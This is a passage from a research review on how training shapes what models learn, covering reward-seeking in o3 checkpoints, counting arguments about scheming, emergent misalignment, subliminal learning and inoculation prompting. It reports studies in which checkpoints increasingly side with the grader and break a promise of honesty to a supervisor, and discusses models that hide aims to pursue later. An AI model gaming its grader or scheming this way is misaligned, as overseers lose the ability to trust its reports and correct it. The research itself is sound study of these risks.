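A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The method creates conflict cases by changing the model's beliefs instead of its inputs. The opposing preference is necessary because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model.

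They then applied this method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leadership, the results changed little over training. The trend is therefore unlikely to have arisen simply because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

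In another experiment, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
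| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Most of the gap between the two conditions therefore comes from the other one, in which the model became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they mention honesty so often, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

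This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run. It doesn't show that a released model behaves this way, since the checkpoints had no safety training. It also doesn't show why the model tried to satisfy the grader, because the measure gives the same result whether a model values reward for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

The o3 result may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The two models come from different developers and were trained differently, so the original finding may still be correct for o3. But the failed replication counts against the idea that this kind of training generally produces reward-seekers.

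*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the difference, using a toy model of training on many tasks. On each task, the model can reason about reward or use a task-specific method, and it can improve at both. Reward-seeking can become dominant because it earns more reward from the start or because the model improves at it faster. Varied tasks also favour it, since practice at guessing what a grader will reward may help on all of them, unlike a trick that works on only one. In simulations, a sufficiently varied set of tasks could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at first, but only if it earned more reward on average and transferred between tasks at least as well as the task-specific methods.

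If o3 trained on a wider range of tasks than Olmo 3, the toy model would predict a difference in the observed direction, but nobody has compared the two in this way. The author calls several of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task has no effect on how well reward-seeking works there. A commenter pointed out that if reward-seeking depends on task skills anyway, the model being trained may do better to develop those skills directly. Another difficulty is that varied tasks also favour general skills, such as arithmetic, that have nothing to do with graders.

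### Reinforcement learning and other stages of training

Most of a chatbot's behaviour may come from training other than reinforcement learning, even if reinforcement learning can change a model's goals. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported an experiment in which they gave Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. These models behaved much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on a programming task, and in replies to 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

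OpenAI found that rewarding a model for good behaviour in one field can improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations to reinforcement learning in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. When the added conversations were all about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other fields, and it still improved on health when they excluded health and science.

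In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, with 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. They found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

| Study | Models | What differed | Result |
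|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | o3 checkpoints | Amount of reinforcement learning | More siding with the grader |
| vigji | Olmo 3 | Before or after reinforcement learning | No such effect |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Supervised fine-tuning alone or full training | Similar behaviour on safety tests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | An OpenAI model | Some reward for beneficial traits or none | Better on 44 of 53 benchmarks |
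| Samyani and Jozdien | GPT-OSS-20B and others | Training for beneficial traits | Broad gains on GPT-OSS-20B, much weaker elsewhere |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Google DeepMind measured how models behave, while Højmark and colleagues measured how behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader. Two models could cheat equally often but differ in how much their behaviour depends on those beliefs. The Gemini result also concerns the particular reinforcement learning that Google used, and the OpenAI result shows that adding a small amount of different data can change the outcome.

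The Gemini result may also understate the influence of reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that fine-tuning data written partly by another model can pass on that model's traits, even after filtering. If reinforcement learning shaped the earlier model, some effects of that training would reach the new model through supervised fine-tuning.

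OpenAI's result has more than one possible explanation. Honest answers about health may have similar gradients to honest answers about law, perhaps because both are typical of the same persona, so rewarding the first promotes the second. Alternatively, the model may have learned that graders reward honesty, and so behaved honestly on benchmarks that also have graders. The better scores on reward hacking don't rule this out, because a reward-seeker wouldn't cheat on a test that it expects to penalise cheating. Running the test by Højmark and colleagues on the model before and after the added training would help distinguish these explanations.

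### Counting the possible goals

Researchers have disagreed about whether training would tend to produce schemers, models that behave well in order to pursue hidden aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a counting argument that it would. A model with almost any long-term goal might have reason to perform well in training, to protect that goal and gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. On this argument, many more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so one should expect a schemer without some reason to think otherwise.

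Carlsmith finds the argument more persuasive when it doesn't rely on an exact count. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training prevents it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. A network can label 1,000 new texts as code or prose in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, whatever its performance on the training data, and only one is entirely correct. If every way were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance on new texts. Real networks do far better, so counting functions is a bad guide to what they learn. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming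 arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their example refutes the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely, but a count that weights each possibility by its likelihood can still favour scheming. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one intended goal would all earn the same reward. The probability of a schemer is 99.9% if all the goals are equally likely, but about 9% if the intended goal is 10,000 times as likely as any single scheming goal. Singular learning theory would base the weights on volumes in parameter space, but nobody has measured those volumes for either kind of goal, so the theory doesn't yet support either side.

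Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate component, as though training filled an empty slot in the model with one of many possible goals. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. The CoinRun agent fits this description well, since "go right" summarises what it did. Whether a language model has a separate goal is partly an empirical question. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when researchers changed its beliefs about the grader, so those beliefs have some causal role. But this falls well short of showing that the model has a long-term goal separate from its behaviour.

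Under the covariance rule, if schemers and well-intentioned models earn exactly the same reward, selection doesn't change their ratio in the idealised policy, so the result depends on how common each was beforehand. But a schemer might earn slightly less, for instance because it spends some of its reasoning on hidden plans. If it earns 0.01 less per attempt, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 units of training time. That much training is about 250 times as long as the trait in the first example needed to grow from 10% to 50%, so training might end before such a small difference has much effect.

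Under ordinary policy gradients, the starting proportions matter even more, because training amplifies whichever motive is more common. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on human text and usually after supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers, which should make some motives far more common than others. This weakens any argument that gives every possible goal equal weight. This starting point is less reassuring about reward-seeking, because a model that has read about graders and tests may already reason about them in some of its first attempts.

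## How far the outcome can be predicted before training

In some cases, researchers can already predict which of several known, competing features a model will learn, as the held-out tests of feature strengths showed. Emergent misalignment is harder to predict, because researchers have to work out how far one narrow kind of harm will spread and which questions will trigger it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for predictors in the training run, the pre-trained model and the prompts. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code, on bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice, and on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. Other models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions for harmlessness, from 0 to 100.

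### Misalignment rises as training loss falls

In most cases, each halving of the training loss increased misalignment by a similar amount. One dataset may therefore seem more harmful than another only because a higher learning rate made the model learn it more thoroughly.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere. They trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice using 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly, which might move the model from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better behaviour score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in scores.

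| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest gap in harmlessness | Correlation between loss and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions for emergent misalignment | 24 | 17.0 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions about harmful topics | 24 | 15.7 | 0.45 |
| Questions about harmful topics | 320 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

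The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest gap between two runs mostly reflects chance when the test is short. That gap nearly disappeared on the longer tests. No schedule produced a solution that fitted the financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better.

Such a solution may still exist. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar loss curves, so all the runs may have reached the same solution. The loss is also unknown until training is under way. A developer could use it to decide when to stop, but would have to forecast the loss itself to predict misalignment before training.

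### Forecasting the score of each question

The average hides large differences between questions. After one Qwen model was trained on insecure code, its harmlessness scores on the standard questions ranged from 74 to almost 100. To predict such differences, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations for each question before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured how far these extended along 150 random directions, squared the results, and used them to predict the later scores with Lasso, a form of linear regression that ignores inputs that add little.

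They fitted the regression to some questions and tested it on the rest, using the measure

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The table gives results for activations from the pre-trained model and from the instruction-trained model, which the researchers later fine-tuned. Each range covers the results from reading the activations at the last token and from averaging them over the prompt.

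| Training data and test questions | R², pre-trained model | R², instruction-trained model | Typical error when guessing the average | Typical error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, 1,414 general questions | 0.41–0.44 | 0.39–0.44 | 26.5 | 19.7–20.6 |
| Financial advice, 320 questions on harmful topics | 0.46–0.48 | 0.49–0.52 | 24.1 | 16.4–17.5 |
| Insecure code, 320 questions on harmful topics | 0.27–0.32 | 0.22–0.38 | 24.0 | 18.6–20.8 |

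When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, R² fell to about zero, so the relationship is real. But an R² of 0.44 reduces the typical error by only a quarter (√(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.75), and the forecast for a single question is still typically off by 20 points. Such forecasts could help a developer choose which groups of questions to test first, but they would not show that the model is safe on any one of them.

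Part of what the regression explains may have little to do with how misalignment spreads. Some questions hardly allow a harmful answer, and the regression could detect that from the activations. It also predicts results for new questions, not for new training runs. Because it learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, a developer would have to train the model before using the regression.

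Half or more of the variance remains unexplained in nearly every case. Each score was an average over at least 50 answers, so random sampling of the answers can account for at most about 9% of the variance. The rest of the unexplained variance could come from aspects of the questions that the regression missed, from the training data or from chance in the training run. The pattern across questions differed between datasets, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it would have been the same if the original model alone determined the outcome.

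Li and colleagues came closer to a true forecast by measuring the distance between a question and the average training prompt, which requires no scores from the fine-tuned model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after training and −0.07 before it. They kept only questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

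The figure still somewhat overstates how well the measure predicts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation that Zhang and colleagues tried to predict, and they reported the result for the layer that worked best. For three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a question is. The measure ranks questions but does not predict how misaligned the model will be overall.

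Activations have predicted the spread of harmless facts more accurately. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave familiar facts new labels. Cities in Asia, for example, might be labelled "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the cities without explaining the rule, then tested whether the models labelled the others correctly, and repeated this for 70 relations in 11 language models. Within each model, how well the labels generalised correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on the original facts did not explain this correlation. As with feature strengths, the researchers knew which feature might generalise and could measure it directly.

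### The same training with different results

A forecast that uses only the data, the pre-trained model and the training settings is the same for every random seed, so if the results differ between seeds, even the best such forecast will be wrong about some runs.

The 100 BERT models trained by McCoy and colleagues show how large this error can be. All of them started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average. On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The best single forecast of a model's accuracy on these pairs is therefore 19%, and it would typically miss by 17 points.

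The swapped pairs are one of five kinds of sentence pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Average accuracy on the five kinds ranged from 1% to 45%. A theory that predicted all five averages exactly would still explain only about 56% of the variance in accuracy across models and kinds, because the other 44% comes from differences between seeds. This limit applies only to forecasts of single runs.

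McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could equally well reach many different solutions, so small chance differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss. Moving from one group to the other in parameter space means passing through worse solutions.

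### Models that change mode during pre-training

The outcome can also depend on exactly when pre-training stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests many checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families with open training data, on conflict cases. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correct answer to the next sum breaks the series, so the model's response shows whether it is calculating or just counting.

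The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 solved 81% of these sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such jumps mode-hopping. They also found them in several other tests, including one of whether a model goes by what is true or by what sounds true.

Fine-tuning had equally unstable effects. When the researchers fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. A forecast based on the code alone would therefore be wrong about even the direction of the change for some checkpoints.

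Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** Scores on ten common datasets stayed steady throughout pre-training.
- **Strict scoring.** The jumps also appeared in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
- **Unstable training steps.** One further step hardly changed the results, even at a high learning rate.
- **Oscillation around one solution.** Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

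One proposed explanation is that general and shallow mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity, and the most recent training text determines which one dominates. In a small trial, the model kept calculating when pre-training continued on text from stretches that had favoured calculation in the original run, and kept counting when the text came from stretches that had favoured counting. The trial used only the test with sums, so the explanation is still tentative.

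The checkpoints on either side of a jump were 20 billion tokens apart, less than 1% of the training up to that point. They had the same size, architecture and source of data, so a theory that uses only those inputs would predict the same behaviour for both. A theory could instead use measurements of the exact checkpoint. Wen and colleagues suspect that the representations needed for generalisation break and recover, but they did not test whether measuring the activations would reveal this. One measurement might not be enough, since results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints.

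### A trait that the data never mention

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes their main experiments. A teacher model with a preference for owls continued sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal. Students of misaligned teachers also gave more misaligned answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

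Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references remained after the filtering. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't identify which ones were associated with a trait. A stronger objection to Hickok's explanation is that the effect appeared only when the teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of one base model. A hidden reference to owls should influence any student able to interpret it.

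The features visible in the training text aren't enough to predict subliminal learning. Two student models built on different base models can train on identical numbers, and only one of them may develop a preference for owls. The text is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The explanation of Cloud and colleagues relies on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a form with five steps:

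1. Learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point.
2. This also changes the teacher's other outputs, including its numbers. They change by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each parameter affects each output.
3. The student learns to match those outputs. Its first step of gradient descent is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
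4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's move is proportional to Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|². This is a square, so it can't be negative. It is positive unless the teacher's move left the outputs unchanged.
5. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small step of gradient descent, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. A student that moves partly in that direction strengthens the trait too.

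For example, suppose the teacher and the student each have only two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. A model's liking for owls is a, and its number output is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls moves its a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student learns to output 1 by changing both parameters equally, so it ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and gains half of the teacher's liking for owls from the numbers alone.

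In a student with a different base model, the number output might be b − a. Learning to output 1 would then move a to −0.5, which would lower the student's preference for owls.

### Where the guarantee ends

The argument covers only the first training step of a student that starts near the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists through a full training run. They used a small network with extra outputs that have no task of their own, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, and the student only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs for images of random noise. The student's training data contained no digits or labels.

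The students recognised 55% of digits on average, against 10% by chance. The gradients for copying the ghost outputs and for recognising digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the ghost outputs as well as before. A weak but persistent overlap was therefore enough to transfer the skill. However, accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across 100 seeds, so the argument predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

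The outputs that the student copies must also reflect the relevant part of how training changed the teacher. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs for digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, and convolutional networks passed on almost none. Zhang and Chen also measured how much of the teacher's change is visible in the copied outputs, using only the starting model and the teachers. This measure correctly ranked the networks by how much confusion they passed on, but its value for the narrow network was only 0.11.

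Researchers can partly predict which traits a teacher language model will pass to a student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the vector to the original model and recorded how often it named that animal as its favourite. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained students named the animal. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

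That is a real forecast, but it requires knowing the teacher's trait. The effect also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, and an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transferring the trait, although another group reports that it can transfer the trait with careful tuning.

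Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at a particular LoRA rank, which limits how many independent directions the added weights can use. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trainable. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student to like wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves with that prompt, but only 0.9% did with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The random seed used to generate the numbers in the training data mattered much more than the seed used in training, so two datasets made in the same way can have different effects.

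### What each account would have predicted

The table shows the most natural forecast from each account of supervised training.

| Account | Emergent misalignment | Different seeds and checkpoints | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest-learned feature wins | Broad harm, if it is faster to learn than harm in one field | Similar results when one feature is much faster | No transfer, since the text has no feature related to the trait |
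| The simplest adequate solution wins | Broad harm, if it is simpler than harm in one field | The same solution in nearly every run | Transfer, if the trait gives a simple way to fit the numbers |
| Pre-trained representations decide | More harm on questions close to the training data | No difference between seeds, possible differences between checkpoints | Transfer of traits that the model represents strongly |
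| The model infers the author | Broad harm that fits the character of the author | No difference between seeds | Transfer between copies of the same model |

For emergent misalignment, the predictions of the first two accounts depend on a condition that someone has to measure. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned broad misalignment more easily than misalignment in a single field. This supports both accounts, but neither predicts which questions will get harmful answers.

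The wide variation among BERT models across repeated runs is hard to explain under the simplicity view, because the free-energy formula makes one basin overwhelmingly likely unless two are almost exactly balanced. Mode-hopping is hard to explain under the speed view, because a mechanism with an early lead should keep it, not lose and regain it after trillions of tokens.

The view about pre-trained representations has the best record on individual questions. Its forecasts also depend on the pre-training data, and some direct evidence supports this. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment on a hard task spread further when the model had seen more of the misaligned version in pre-training, but that this made little difference on an easy task. The view can't explain why the 100 BERT models diverged, because they all began with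 the same representations.

The persona view can partly explain subliminal learning. The teacher was the same model playing an owl lover, so its numbers are on average more probable under that persona than under the default one. Updating on them should therefore favour the owl lover, even if no reader could see why. In a different base model, the same persona need not make those numbers any more probable. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's own trait vectors to its activations made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. However, the persona view doesn't explain why the effect disappears when all the weights are trainable.

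The persona view also doesn't fully explain the chemistry data. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, as the view would predict, but training on the top-rated answers caused some too. Answers that sound like a helpful expert should not lead a model to adopt a villain's persona, so the loss of safety training better explains that part of the result.

If training on insecure code only removed a model's safety training, the model should be no more harmful than its pre-trained version. Zhang and colleagues provide a rough test of this, because they also put the standard questions to the pre-trained model. After training on insecure code, the Qwen coding model was more harmful than the pre-trained model on all eight questions that came with a code template, though on some of them only slightly. It was less harmful on 13 of the other 16. The insecure code therefore seems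 to have made the model more harmful in contexts that resemble code, beyond any effect of losing safety training. The comparison is imperfect, because a pre-trained model follows instructions poorly and may give harmless answers only because it misunderstands the question.

None of these experiments used rewards, so the covariance rule for reinforcement learning does not apply to them, but the companion rule for shared parameters does, because it relates the effect of training on one output to the overlap between gradients. Someone could have used this second rule to predict that subliminal learning depends on the starting model, without any list of features, but only if they had thought to compare the gradients for numbers with those for owls.

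## What changes the outcome

A theory that explains why a model learns one feature rather than another should also show how to change that outcome, and the theories imply different methods. If learning speed determines the outcome, trainers can stop a model from learning a feature by removing the error that would drive the learning. If simplicity determines it, they have to make the unwanted solution less accurate or more complex. If pre-trained representations determine it, blocking the relevant representation should be enough. And if the outcome depends on the author the model infers from the examples, changing what they imply about that author should change the result, even if every answer stays the same. Last-layer retraining corrects a model after training, but researchers have also tested several changes to the training itself.

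### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, trainers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in three ways on the same answers to maths problems, which were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits and kept them on other topics. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but still often wrote in capitals. With a training prompt about capitals instead, the model often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals once the prompt was removed.

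The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, answers written to exploit grading criteria, and odd tastes in the arts, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt describing a habit of making subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

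Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a spurious feature. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews that mention ambience have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Prompts that instead named food or shoe size did much worse.

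Wichers and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the effect. For any trait, wanted or not,

strength after training = strength before training + k × (strength in the training data − strength that the prompt already elicits)

The strengths before and after training refer to behaviour without the prompt. The factor k is the share of the change under the training prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts. The table uses invented strengths and sets k to 1.

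| Trait | Before training | In the training data | Elicited by the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 10 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Wanted, unaffected by the prompt | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Wanted, but also raised by the prompt | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The last row explains one of their failures. Inoculating against playfulness also prevented a model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact.

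The formula implies that a prompt works better the more strongly it elicits the unwanted trait before training. In four of the five cases tested, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the pre-trained Qwen 2 model cheat on coding tests, so by the formula none should have worked, yet prompts asking for cheating greatly reduced how much the model learned to cheat.

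Both the speed view and the persona view can explain the main result. On the speed view, the bracket in the formula is like the remaining error in gradient starvation. If the prompt already makes the model write in Spanish, little error remains to train that behaviour. On the persona view, a malicious answer is weak evidence about the Assistant's character when the prompt has asked for malice, just as insecure code is when a teacher requests it.

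Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with it. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Predicting this result would require knowing the model's earlier training as well as the prompt's text and the training data.

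### The conditionalisation objection

Some of the benefit might come from the change of prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model may learn a behaviour only for prompts like those in training, which they call conditionalisation. In the formula, inoculation shrinks the bracket for one trait, whereas conditionalisation lowers k for every trait. An irrelevant prompt that halves k would reduce an unwanted trait from 90 to 50 in the example above, and a wanted one from 80 to 50.

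Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven setups from the two inoculation papers. They trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. They trained others with many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that these models could not tie their behaviour to one fixed string.

| Setup | An irrelevant prompt suppresses some traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Rephrasing brings back the wanted trait |
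|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong evidence | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming the grading criteria | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Cheating on coding tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic but persuasive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

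Rephrasing rarely solved the problem completely, because it usually brought back the unwanted trait too. With insecure code, it removed the benefit of inoculation entirely.

They identify another confound. If a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the loss is low from the start, so the model learns very little of anything rather than learning selectively. The only inoculation prompt that worked in their insecure-code setup was of this kind.

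Riché and Warncke still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well, but they could not determine its share in each setup. They also used weaker models than the original papers and only one random seed per result. Other evidence supports a genuine effect, since placebo and unrelated prompts did much worse in both original papers. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts.

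Some cases of conditionalisation are hard to explain by a preference for simplicity. If a prompt already elicits the behaviour, the rule "misbehave when told to" requires almost no change to the pre-trained weights, so it is the simpler rule and the model should learn it. But a rule that depends on a sentence about Venus adds a condition that the data don't require. A model that preferred simpler rules would ignore the sentence, yet in several setups the model's behaviour depended on it.

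### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model that has learned a behaviour for one kind of prompt may repeat it in response to similar prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. The questions in this set shared a distinctive format. The model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten more models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave that answer at most 1% of the time without the prompt. They gave it almost every time with the prompt restored, so inoculation had strengthened the association when the prompt was present. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the answer back at substantial rates.

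If the model were following the meaning of the prompt, the opposite instruction should have suppressed the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found, using an invented word that marks misaligned text, that negating the prompt often still led to misaligned answers. However, according to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, similarity of wording is an incomplete guide, and a prompt is more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produces activations like those from the inoculation prompt. This favours the view that pre-trained representations decide which feature a model learns, since similarity inside the model seems to determine where a learned behaviour applies.

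Misalignment spreads less to unrelated questions when the model writes its own training data, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, repeating that prompt later made 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%. In that case, prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect.

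Suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not necessarily teach the intended one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim about a maths problem.

### Adding or removing the concept inside the network

Inoculation prompting becomes unreliable when the prompt can't elicit the unwanted behaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Inoculation Adapters* by supplying the unwanted trait through extra weights. They train a small LoRA adapter on examples that show only that trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real task. They then discard the first adapter.

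In one test, the training answers were in French but written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. Models trained with a frozen cipher adapter learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

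An adapter produces the same inoculation effect without containing any instruction or permission. This is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that inoculation worked by giving the model permission, so that bad behaviour no longer counted as disobedience. The speed view easily explains the adapter's effect, because the adapter lowers the training error on the cipher in advance. The persona view can also explain it if one assumes that even an ordinary Assistant would be likely to give such answers with the adapter attached.

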